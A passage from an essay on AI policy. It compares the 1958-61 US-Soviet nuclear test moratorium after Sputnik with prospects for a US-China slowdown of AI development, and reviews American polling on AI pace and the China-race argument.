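The pause in nuclear testing after Sputnik is a stronger case of restraint following a rival's success. The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, a little over a year after the launch. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped as well. The pause lasted almost three years, even though the three countries had no treaty and no inspectors.

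Sputnik helped bring about American support for a ban on nuclear tests. In November 1957 President Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his first full-time science adviser, and moved a committee of leading scientists into the White House. Until then he had heard about testing mainly from the Atomic Energy Commission and its weapons designers, such as Edward Teller, who opposed a ban. Hans Bethe, a physicist on the new committee, led a study of how well the United States could detect Soviet tests. In spring 1958 the committee advised Eisenhower that a ban would be in America's interest, partly because it would help preserve the American lead in warheads.

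That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten ships could detect most tests. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing. The alarm over Sputnik, which most people remember for starting a race, had also brought him advisers who could tell him when it was safe to stop one part of it.

But Sputnik was not the main cause. Radioactive fallout from an American test in 1954 had already turned much of the world against testing, and the Soviet Union had announced its own suspension in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The countries limited only their testing and kept building missiles. The deal attracted Washington because the United States led in warheads. That would be hard to repeat with AI, because Chinese officials object to a pause that preserves an American lead.

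The moratorium ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. It must have prepared in secret, because it carried out dozens of tests in the next two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States resumed testing within weeks. The problem was that one side had prepared to leave while the other was still waiting, unlike in the assurance game, where a surprise makes an honest country look guilty. Even so, in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones.

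Eisenhower and Trump both got new technical advisers around the time of a surprise, but the two sets of advisers held very different views. Sacks and Kratsios were already in or about to join the administration when R1 appeared, and both later used K3 to argue for beating China. If Trump had appointed advisers who shared Killian and Bethe's views, the same surprises might have produced a different policy.

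### What polls show about the China argument

Recent polls give little support to the assumption, often made by American politicians who oppose AI limits, that voters care most about beating China. In an AP-NORC survey from early October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and only 8% thought it too slow. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes the survey and adds that majorities in every party, age group and gender chose "too fast". The survey came after R1, K3 and almost two years of warnings about China.

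In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, a few months after R1, roughly 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Most of them also thought it important for the United States to have better AI than other countries. People evidently don't see the two aims as conflicting, or haven't had to choose between them.

Neither poll measures how a race argument affects opinion, because neither compared people who had just heard a warning about China with people who had not. Schulman's experiments come closer. Respondents gave lower ratings to leaders who warned of decline and then turned to cooperation, but Schulman did not ask about support for limits on AI.

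Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of a survey sample a short passage about K3, then asking everyone whether the government should slow AI down. They would need roughly 1,500 people in each half to reliably detect a five-point fall from 64%. They should also ask separately about limits that China would accept too, because someone who fears falling behind has good reason to oppose an American slowdown but much less reason to oppose a joint one.
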